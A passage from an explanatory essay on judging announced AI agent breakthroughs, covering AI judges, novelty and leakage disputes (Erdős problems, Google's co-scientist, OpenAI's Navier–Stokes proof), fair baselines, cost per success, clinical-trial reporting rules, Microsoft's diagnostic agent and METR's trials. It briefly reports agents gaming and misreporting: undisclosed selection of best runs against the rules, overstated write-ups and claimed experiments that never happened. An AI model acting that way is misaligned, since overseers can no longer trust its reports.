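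Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. It approved 85 claims, and human annotators agreed that 78 of them (92%) were traceable. But it approved only about a quarter of the claims it examined. Most of the claims it couldn't confirm were also traceable according to the annotators, so a reader who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject many traceable claims.

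#### AI models as judges

An AI model given the same evidence confirmed more of the sound claims than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the model and the program together.

They also regraded 30 of the submissions with a judge based on another company's model. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions, so the figure of 21 out of 135 partly reflects how strict the original judge was. When a company reports that an AI judge approved 80% of its agent's work, the number means little unless people have graded a sample of that work themselves and compared their verdicts with the judge's.

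Adding a second model helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If each model misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when the misses are independent, but 20% do when both models miss the same errors.

The article in Le Fil IA is a small example of how this can fail. AI agents wrote it, a second model checked the sources, and the site published it without a human reading it first. It first reports, correctly, that 114 papers failed the integrity check and that several agents had claimed experiments that never took place. By the end, it reports 114 papers with invented experiments, an exaggeration that the checking model apparently let through.

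AI models are more useful for finding errors than for confirming that there are none. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, appeared online. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. People can check each reported problem themselves. If the models had found nothing, readers would have learned much less, because the models could easily have missed an error in 940 pages.

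#### Expert readers

Some faults don't appear in any single number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an evaluation by Owen, *InnovationEval* (2026), in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their traces show that they knew they were doing it. Every reported number could have been real and correctly labelled, but little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the rules didn't allow.

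In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues used a check that is even harder to automate. They gave agents research questions from conference papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may favour their own approach to a question. But these researchers had already worked on the same problems, so they were unusually well placed to judge whether an agent had learned anything worth publishing.

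## Whether the result was new, and compared with what

A correct result can still be an old one. Lean accepts any valid proof, even one that is forty years old, and a maintainer who confirms a security flaw may not know that another researcher has already reported it.

### Four questions in one word

The word "breakthrough" combines four questions: whether a result is correct, new and important, and whether someone else would soon have found it anyway. If an agent multiplies two 50-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the answer is correct and new but unimportant. A theorem can be correct, new and important even if another group would have published it a month later.

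Different claims about a result need different evidence. A verifier can check whether the result is correct. Showing that it is new requires a literature search, which can always miss something. Specialists judge its importance, sometimes over years. To judge what would have happened without the agent, a reader has to know what other people and cheaper tools could already do.

### Where an answer can come from

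When an agent produces a result that somebody else also has, there are several possible explanations:

| Origin | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent found a published solution, online or in what its model had memorised | The trace shows the agent opening the paper, or the argument follows the paper closely |
| Rediscovery | The agent worked out a published result without using the published version | A different argument, and no access to the earlier work |
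| Leakage | Unpublished work reached the agent through training data, a prompt or a rumour | Dated records of what went in, or the same odd notation and mistakes |
| Independent discovery | The agent found something unpublished that nobody had passed to it | Success on a sealed problem, or with a model whose training ended before the related work began |

A trace can show that a model retrieved material from the internet, but a model can also repeat an argument from its training data without looking anything up. The date its training ended is therefore often more informative than the trace.

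First Proof used sealed problems from unpublished research. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* concluded that this left "just raw mathematical reasoning", which slightly overstates the case. There was no posted solution to copy, but a model could still have read a paper that used nearly the same argument on a related problem.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site labelled a problem "open" if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also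 publicised the work, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature.

The searches were still useful, because a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that uses different terms or addresses the problem only in passing, and mathematicians may waste months on a question that somebody has already answered. An announcement that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open would have been accurate and fairly impressive.

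It is easy to mistake a forgotten solution for a new one, because problems with published solutions are the easiest for an agent to "solve". Suppose a list has 600 problems marked open, and 30 of them have a solution somewhere in print. If an agent finds a third of those solutions and solves one in 500 of the other 570 problems itself, it will have ten answers from the literature and about one of its own. Roughly nine in ten of its successes would then be retrieval, even though only one problem in 20 had a published solution. A company that announces solutions to a batch of old problems should therefore describe its literature search, and ideally have a specialist in each problem repeat it.

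The episode is a poor reason to doubt OpenAI's later mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI model found what Smithsonian Magazine describes as a clever solution to an Erdős problem posed in 1946. Bloom, who had caught the previous error, co-authored the paper that verified the company's May proof. Tech Jack Solutions points out that he had every reason to be sceptical, and his confirmation is stronger evidence than praise from a partner would be.

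### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank scientific hypotheses, in February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. These pieces build their own protein shells but take the tails they need from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The team had found that the pieces can use tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter.

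The co-scientist ranked this explanation first among five hypotheses after two days, while the team had worked on the problem for about a decade. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

New Scientist reported in March 2025 that much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread, and had given it to the system. When they wrote the paper, they thought the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell. The remaining step for the co-scientist was to drop that restriction. Penadés agreed that all the parts had been published separately and said the system had put them together.

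The hypothesis was new, at least outside Penadés's laboratory, but it was much closer to the published work than "a decade in two days" suggests. The time comparison is also unfair to the scientists, because their decade included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true, while the co-scientist only proposed it. They also knew by then which question was worth asking. A better baseline would be to give the 2023 paper and the same question to a dozen outside microbiologists and an ordinary chatbot, and count how many put the tail explanation among their five best guesses. If most of them did, the co-scientist's success would mean rather little.

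### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

> ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f an outside force, while Δu represents friction within the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D, would settle the official problem. Statements A and B are that flows without an outside force stay smooth. C and D are that breakdown, or "blowup", can occur, with a smooth outside force allowed.

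On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes unbounded while its energy stays finite.

*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the proof paper, explains that any incompressible flow satisfies the equation if the force f is defined as whatever is left over, so allowing a force can sound like cheating. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while f stays smooth, which requires terms that grow without limit to cancel one another very precisely.

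#### Where the result stands

The result is correct. OpenAI published a Lean formalisation with the paper, and mathematicians have since worked through the argument. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University first wrote an exposition, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), in which they called OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claimed no original contribution of their own. By 27 November they had a shorter proof, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which replaces several stages of the original construction. By contrast, the Riemann proof still lacks a complete account for human readers.

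The prize is a separate matter. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money.

The result's importance was more open to argument. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, the problem as written is solved, but many experts think of it as having no force, and some might call the solution a loophole. Two later developments weaken this objection. Lei and Ren show that the force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof of blowup with no force. According to a late addition to *On a potential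 type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), they say Claude found the proof under their guidance.

#### The dispute over leaked work

Alpöge and Buckmaster were also on the other side of the dispute in September. They had been using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to study blowup with smooth forces. In August they proved it for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and had checked the proof in Lean by 22 August. They published late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement.

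According to Buckmaster, as reported by Scientific American, OpenAI heard about the two mathematicians' work and then concentrated on forcing, the approach they were using. The two had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions and was told it did not, but got no answer when he asked whether the sessions had been used to train it. Popular AI also reports him saying he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

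OpenAI agrees that a rumour started the project. On 1 September its researchers heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set their newest model to work on all the open ones. They gave versions A and B of Navier–Stokes to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents then solved an unforced form of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. The work therefore involved much more than the "single prompt" mentioned in Scientific American's first report.

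OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck as saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

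#### What the evidence supports

"Leakage" covers several routes here, and the evidence differs for each.

The rumour was partly wrong, since the pair had solved Euler and not a Millennium problem, but it persuaded OpenAI to spend millions of dollars in a promising week. Knowing that somebody has succeeded is valuable even without details of the method.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the forcing strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The two had built blowups from an infinite series of layers, but adding up the layers made the force rough. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to theirs and to their work with Fan Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites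 this published work, and its agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Agents with that copy and versions C and D could well have chosen forcing themselves, so the choice is weak evidence of a leak.

Differences between the proofs give some evidence against copying. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) compares the constructions. Alpöge and Buckmaster use the flow built so far to amplify each new, finer layer of oscillation. OpenAI's agents start with a collapsing vortex and add pulses that supply its missing momentum. These differences make it unlikely that the agents worked from the pair's proof, though a model could still have picked up a general idea from their drafts.

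Training is the route that outsiders can't assess. The pair made their main advance on 15 August, and OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August, so the dates don't rule it out. Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. So far there is no public evidence that the pair's sessions reached this model.

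OpenAI's offer to recognise the pair's priority doesn't show that there was a leak. By OpenAI's account, it made the offer on 6 September, the day before Buckmaster went public, because it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the offer as a response to the allegation, and reasons that a company which thought the allegation baseless would hardly have made it. The article is right, though, that no formal proof can settle where the ideas came from.

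An outside auditor could learn much more by searching the training data for the pair's drafts and finding the first mention of the successful approach in the agents' traces. The most direct test would be to repeat the project with a model trained without those sessions, but that would be expensive, and a single failure wouldn't prove much.

Someone would probably have found the proof anyway, though nobody can say when. In September Alpöge and Buckmaster had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, and ten weeks later they had a proof for the version without a force. By then they could read OpenAI's paper, so their speed in November doesn't show how fast they would have been without it.

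### Choosing a fair baseline

#### One engineer and one agent

The programmer embedding-shapes, who had criticised Cursor's browser, was annoyed enough to build another. Willison (2026) reports in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* that this 20,000-line browser used no outside code libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. It displayed Willison's blog correctly except for one missing picture. Cursor's project had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many.

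Willison had expected a browser to need an elaborate harness and millions of lines of code, but he changed his mind. The comparison is weak evidence about autonomy, though, because a talented engineer steered the single Codex agent for three days, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's agents during a run. The two browsers also had different aims, and two people's impressions of a few pages are weak grounds for ranking them. It would have been much better to run both browsers on the same public set of tests and count the engineer's hours.

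#### AISLE and the selected code

When AISLE compared small models with Claude Mythos, it showed them selected pieces of code. That makes the task much easier, because finding a flaw usually also involves deciding where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), five of them flawed. A small model flags 90% of flawed functions but also 10% of sound ones. A better model flags the same 90% but only 0.1% of sound ones. Shown just the five flawed functions, the two models do equally well. On the whole program, each finds four or five flaws, but the small model adds about 1,000 false alarms and the better one about ten. AISLE's comparison gave no false-alarm rate, so it couldn't distinguish between two such models.

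AISLE's defenders reply that the exercise was meant only to show that many models can recognise these flaws, and that a good harness can do the searching. They point out that AISLE's own system had been finding unknown flaws in carefully reviewed software for months. That record is evidence for the system as a whole, and it supports the claim better than the test on selected code does. One sceptic asked why nobody had already found the remaining flaws if ordinary models were enough, given that Anthropic's search of one operating system had cost only about $20,000.

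A fair test would run several models in the same harness, on the whole program and with an equal budget, and count both confirmed flaws and false alarms. Cloudflare's trial of several models in one harness came closer to this.

#### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI used a human result as the baseline in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. Two models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

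If the standard method scored 60 points and the human one 70, those results would be 61.5 and 60.2. A company could truthfully announce that either agent had "improved on the standard method", and readers would need the human baseline to see how small the improvement was. The agents also overstated their results in their own write-ups.

Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores reflect both invention and memory. The baseline is also demanding, because Epoch AI compared the agents with the idea that worked, and people had presumably tried many others that failed. To learn how agents compare with a typical researcher, Epoch AI would have to give several researchers the same starting point and budget.

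### Cost per success

Baselines should include money, and the most useful figure is usually the cost per success:

> cost per success = (spending on all attempts + cost of human checking) / verified successes

The spending includes failed attempts because nobody knows in advance which ones will fail. In a hypothetical example, two agents look for security flaws, and a specialist paid $100 an hour needs two hours to check each report.

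| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage, all runs | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Reports to check | 100 | 400 |
| Human checking | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Confirmed flaws | 10 | 8 |
| Model usage per confirmed flaw | $2,000 | $250 |
| Full cost per confirmed flaw | $4,000 | $10,250 |

Y's maker could advertise flaws at $250 each, an eighth of X's price, although Y costs more than twice as much as X when the cost of having people read the reports is included. Y would become cheaper overall if a program could reject every false report for $1 per report. People would then have to read only the real ones, and the full cost per flaw would fall to $2,210 for X and $500 for Y.

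Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) multiplied the 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the agents produced on the Navier–Stokes proof by GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens, which gives $6.5 million. But the agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which would cost $15 million at the same price. Live Science reports that OpenAI's representatives also said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. Bubeck estimated that OpenAI's own computing cost was lower, at several million dollars.

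The cost per success at public prices is $15 million if only Navier–Stokes counts, and $7.5 million if the Euler result counts too. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who steered the agents, the 17 hours Astra spent on the Lean version, or the training of the model. Both are also a very rough guide to what the next Millennium problem would cost, because they are based on only one or two successes.

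## What clinical trials have to report

Drug companies also have failures they would rather not publish, and medicine has had decades longer than the AI industry to write rules about them. Its strictest rules are for randomised trials, in which patients are assigned at random to a new treatment or the alternative, so that the groups differ only in their treatment and by luck.

The main checklist for reporting such trials is CONSORT, which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. It opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

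### What CONSORT asks for

Researchers are supposed to enter a trial in a public registry before it starts, and their report has to give the registry's name, the trial's number and the date of registration. This is a form of preregistration, which means making a public, dated record of a study's plan and measures before the results are known. Outsiders can then see that a trial took place even if nobody publishes the results.

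In the trial's plan, researchers name a primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. A useless drug has a 64% chance of passing the usual 5% threshold on at least one of twenty independent measures. Researchers who add or change an outcome after the trial starts have to say so and explain why.

A flow diagram then shows, for each group, how many participants were assigned to it, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many were included in the final analysis. Google DeepMind's stage-by-stage figures for Aletheia's trial on Erdős problems come close to such a diagram.

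The report also has to specify which patients each analysis includes. The usual safeguard is to count all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose 100 patients are assigned to a drug and 100 to a placebo. Forty of the drug patients stop taking it because it isn't helping, and 36 of the other 60 recover. In the placebo group, 40 recover. If the analysis leaves out the dropouts, the drug's recovery rate is 60%, well above the placebo's 40%. If it includes them and none of them recovered, the drug's rate is 36%, slightly worse than placebo. A company that leaves out runs in which its agent crashed makes the same mistake as leaving out the dropouts.

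Finally, researchers have to report the harms in each group and how they looked for them. A finding of "no serious side effects" is much more reassuring if doctors examined every patient monthly than if they waited for patients to complain.

CONSORT covers only reporting. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade a trial's quality, since a poor trial could satisfy all 30 items if its report described its faults accurately.

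### Extra items for AI systems

In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) extended the CONSORT guidelines with 14 items for trials of treatments that include AI. Under the extended guidelines, called CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the system they used. According to the explanation of that item, they should also say whether the system changed during the trial.

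Several items concern the people who work with the AI. In some trials, for example, a doctor chooses which clips from a bowel examination the AI will search for growths. Researchers should report who chose the clips and how much expertise it took. Otherwise, when a growth is missed, readers can't tell whether the AI or the doctor was at fault. Researchers should also explain how the AI's output affected decisions, and report any analysis of the AI's errors or justify not doing one.

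A separate guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers small, early studies in real clinics. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) treat the doctors who use a system as study participants, because an experienced user may get better results from the same software. The checklist includes how researchers recruited and trained these doctors, how the doctors' performance changed with practice, and when they overrode the system.

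DECIDE-AI also recommends reporting every change to the system during the study, with its date, the reason and any effect on the results. Such a record would suit projects like Nicholas Carlini's C compiler, where he kept adding tests as the agents ran into trouble. A dated list of those tests, with the agents' progress before and after each, would show how much he contributed much better than the phrase "without active human intervention" does.

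Most of these items have a clear counterpart for agents:

| Item in a trial report | Counterpart in an agent announcement |
|---|---|
| Registration | A public, dated list of tasks, measures and planned runs |
| Prespecified primary outcome | The definition of success, fixed before the runs |
| Changes after the start | Tasks, tests or measures that the company changed, and why |
| Participant flow | Tasks chosen, attempts started, answers submitted, answers confirmed |
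| Analysis of everyone assigned | A success rate that includes crashed and abandoned runs |
| Harms | False reports, broken features, actions the agent had no permission for |
| AI version | The model, its settings and the harness |
| Selection of input data | Who chose the tasks and files, and by what rule |
| Human–AI interaction | Prompts, hints, approvals and repairs |
| User expertise | Whether a specialist or an ordinary customer ran the agent |
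| Error analysis | What kinds of failure occurred, and how the company found them |
| Access | Whether outsiders can use the same system |

### Evidence that the rules matter

The best evidence on unpublished trials comes from antidepressants, because drug companies must give the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the results of all their main trials to get a drug approved. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the figures:

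| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

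A negative trial can look positive in print without anyone inventing data. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* reports that some articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome for a secondary one. Five other articles reported a negative result but still concluded in the abstract that the drug worked.

Reporting has since improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals in a form that matched the FDA's verdict, but only seven of the 15 negative ones did. That was far better than before, and the journals exaggerated the drugs' effect by half as much. Medical journals had begun to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies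 to report results. These rules probably helped, though the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished.

Even in the FDA's data, the newer drugs worked better than placebo. Selective publication had exaggerated a real effect, so a reader who dismissed the drugs altogether would also have been wrong.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) studies the effect of registration using 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers didn't register such trials in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, all of them registered, only two (8%) did.

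The drop is too large to be chance, but registration may not explain all of it. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, so new treatments had less room to improve on it, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest benefits. A comparison of two periods can't separate these causes. The study is good evidence that early results were too optimistic or later ones were harder to achieve, but weaker evidence that registration alone cuts the success rate by 49 percentage points.

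Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the report. The COMPare project, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre, compared the two for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of them (87%), the team found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying so. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, and some editors rejected the criticism. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, but the discrepancies still appeared in print. A company's promise to follow a checklist is therefore worth much more if outsiders can check the result against a dated plan.

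Exaggeration can also occur after the research is finished. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described and the news stories that followed. A third of the releases contained a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. When a release contained this kind of exaggeration, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

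The study was observational, and journalists may have exaggerated some findings whatever the press release said. Still, it suggests that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists is already in the press release. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so a company may lose less publicity than it fears by stating the limits of a result.

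### How well researchers comply

The CONSORT checklist seems to make trial reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 items. Careful researchers may prefer those journals anyway, so the checklist may not have caused the difference.

Trials report some of the AI items far more often than others. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials against CONSORT-AI and found that the median trial met 90% of the items. But only 20% of the trials stated the version of the algorithm, 31% gave access to the full protocol, and 42% explained whether outsiders could get the system or its code. A trial can therefore meet most of the items and still omit details that another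 team would need to repeat the work.

Reporting looks much worse in trials of newer systems. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports of trials that tested generative AI, nearly all of it large language models. They judged that 23% of the reports fully reported the version of the AI, 34% the human–AI interaction and 36% the errors. Martindale and colleagues had put the figure for human–AI interaction at 97%.

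Much of that gap comes from the scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply to a trial. Ko and colleagues left such cases out and split each item into questions that researchers had to answer in full. By that standard, a report that named its model but didn't state whether the model had changed during the trial would fail the item on versions. The reviews agree that researchers often leave the version unclear, although it is one of the easiest things to report.

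Ko and colleagues also argue that CONSORT-AI is out of date. It doesn't require trials to report the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the model's settings or how users reached it, and each of these can change what a language model does.

Studies show similar gaps when checked against DECIDE-AI. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 studies of AI for this eye disease met 85% of the guideline's general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. Several of the studies came out before the guideline, so they show what researchers omit without it and are only weak evidence of whether it works.

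Readers who use a chatbot to do the scoring have reason to be cautious about the result. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* found that three AI models scored the same 20 trial reports at 81%, 64% and 55% average compliance.

### Microsoft's diagnostic agent

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic agent, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. The announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), came with a detailed paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025).

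MAI-DxO is a harness in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One tracks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests, and the other three challenge the leading theory, watch the costs and check for mistakes. It was tested on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent started with a short summary of each patient, asked questions and ordered tests, and then had one chance to name the disease. A second AI model had the case file, answered the agent's questions and invented plausible results for tests the real doctors had never ordered.

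This was a simulation without patients, so neither CONSORT nor DECIDE-AI strictly applies. Microsoft did make a comparison with doctors, though, and the items are a good test of how well it reported that comparison:

| Item | In the announcement | What the paper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Missing | The team hid the 56 newest cases from the developers until it had settled its methods |
| Primary outcome | Partly: the share of correct diagnoses | "Correct" means at least 4 out of 5 on a scale that doctors wrote |
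| Numbers analysed | Partly: 304 cases and 21 doctors | The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases |
| AI version | Given: MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 | Five settings, with different costs |
| Comparison group | Partly: doctors without colleagues, textbooks or AI | All were generalists, and they couldn't use search engines |
| Errors and harms | Partly: everyday cases need more testing | None of the patients was healthy, so nobody could measure false alarms |
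| Access | Given: the system is not publicly available | The prompt for the plain models |

Microsoft satisfies the last item by saying that outsiders can't use the system, a reminder that reporting something well doesn't make it good.

The announcement says that the doctors worked on "the same tasks", but the AI's 85.5% comes from all 304 cases and the doctors' 20% from 56. This difference doesn't favor the AI, since Nori and colleagues report that AI systems tended to do better on the 56. The doctors completed 764 of a possible 1,176 diagnoses, or 65%. They received the cases in random order, so the ones they didn't complete shouldn't be systematically harder, unless doctors skipped those they found difficult.

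The restrictions on the doctors matter more. Microsoft sensibly banned search engines because the published answers were online, but a family doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, consult a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. These doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty. The best of them got 41% right, so normal resources would have had to help a great deal to close the gap with the agent. The result is strong evidence that the agent could solve such puzzles, but only weak evidence of how it compares with the care patients normally receive. A fairer test would use unpublished cases and let doctors consult their usual books and colleagues.

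King and Nori also write that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than the doctors. Both can be true, but not of the headline score:

| | Correct | Cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Plain o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |

The setting that scored 85.5% cost well over twice as much as the doctors, while the one that cost less than the doctors scored about 80%. The last row shows that most of the accuracy came from o3 and most of the savings from the harness. King and Nori say MAI-DxO improved every model they tested. According to the paper, the standard version's gain in accuracy with o3 was not statistically significant, though the savings were.

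The same model, o3, diagnosed the patients and marked the answers. Microsoft dealt with this fairly well by having its own doctors mark 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. The doctors disagreed with the model in only five cases, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

Press coverage left out some of the announcement's limits. The headline of *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025), in Fortune, continues "four times more accurately than doctors". The article also says that Microsoft trained the tool on the US medical licensing exam, but King and Nori had mentioned that exam only as an older test that was now too easy.

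Microsoft called MAI-DxO a research demonstration and said it was working with health organisations to test the system in practice. To show a benefit to patients, a trial would have to assign patients or clinics at random to care with or without the system, and count unnecessary tests and false alarms as well as correct diagnoses.

### METR's trials with programmers

Many claims about agents rest on users' estimates of how much time the agents save them. METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

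Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it, and the programmer would believe it had taken 80.

Nobody does the same task twice from scratch, so the programmers had no direct way to notice the error. Comparing their times with and without AI on ordinary work wouldn't have revealed it either, because people choose when to use it. If they save AI for easy tasks, those tasks will be quick whether or not it helps. Random assignment spreads easy and hard tasks across both conditions.

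The 19% figure has a 95% interval of about 2% to 39%. It applies to early-2025 tools and to programmers who already knew their code well, so it is not a guide to current agents. The study is still useful because it showed that experienced professionals misjudged even the direction of the effect.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, had a selection problem that randomisation can't solve. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. The trial could randomise only the tasks that people submitted, which were probably those where AI helped least. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger than a year earlier. *Vibe Coding*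 (2026) notes that METR also warned about selection and called its evidence "very weak". Those caveats are useful because the 18% figure alone would have made an attractive headline.

Speed is only one outcome. *Vibe Coding* reports data on 22,000 programmers from Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering work. Individual programmers' gains persisted, but code review time and the number of bugs and incidents grew several times faster. An announcement that covered only the gains would be like a drug trial that left out side effects.

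### How far the comparison with medicine holds

An announcement of a single feat is closer to a case report, in which doctors describe one patient, than to a trial. The 2013 CARE guideline for case reports has a 13-item checklist that includes the patient's history, a timeline, the treatment and the outcome. It doesn't require doctors to report how many other patients they treated. CARE is a more sensible standard than CONSORT for an existence claim such as the Riemann proof, and a dated timeline of who contributed what is probably the most valuable item to borrow.

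A verified feat can be stronger evidence than a case report. Patients often recover without treatment, so one recovery is weak evidence that a drug works. An open theorem stays unproved until a person or an agent proves it, so the remaining doubt is which of them supplied the decisive idea. But a company that claims its agent beats doctors or saves a fifth of people's time is making the kind of claim that trials are designed to test.

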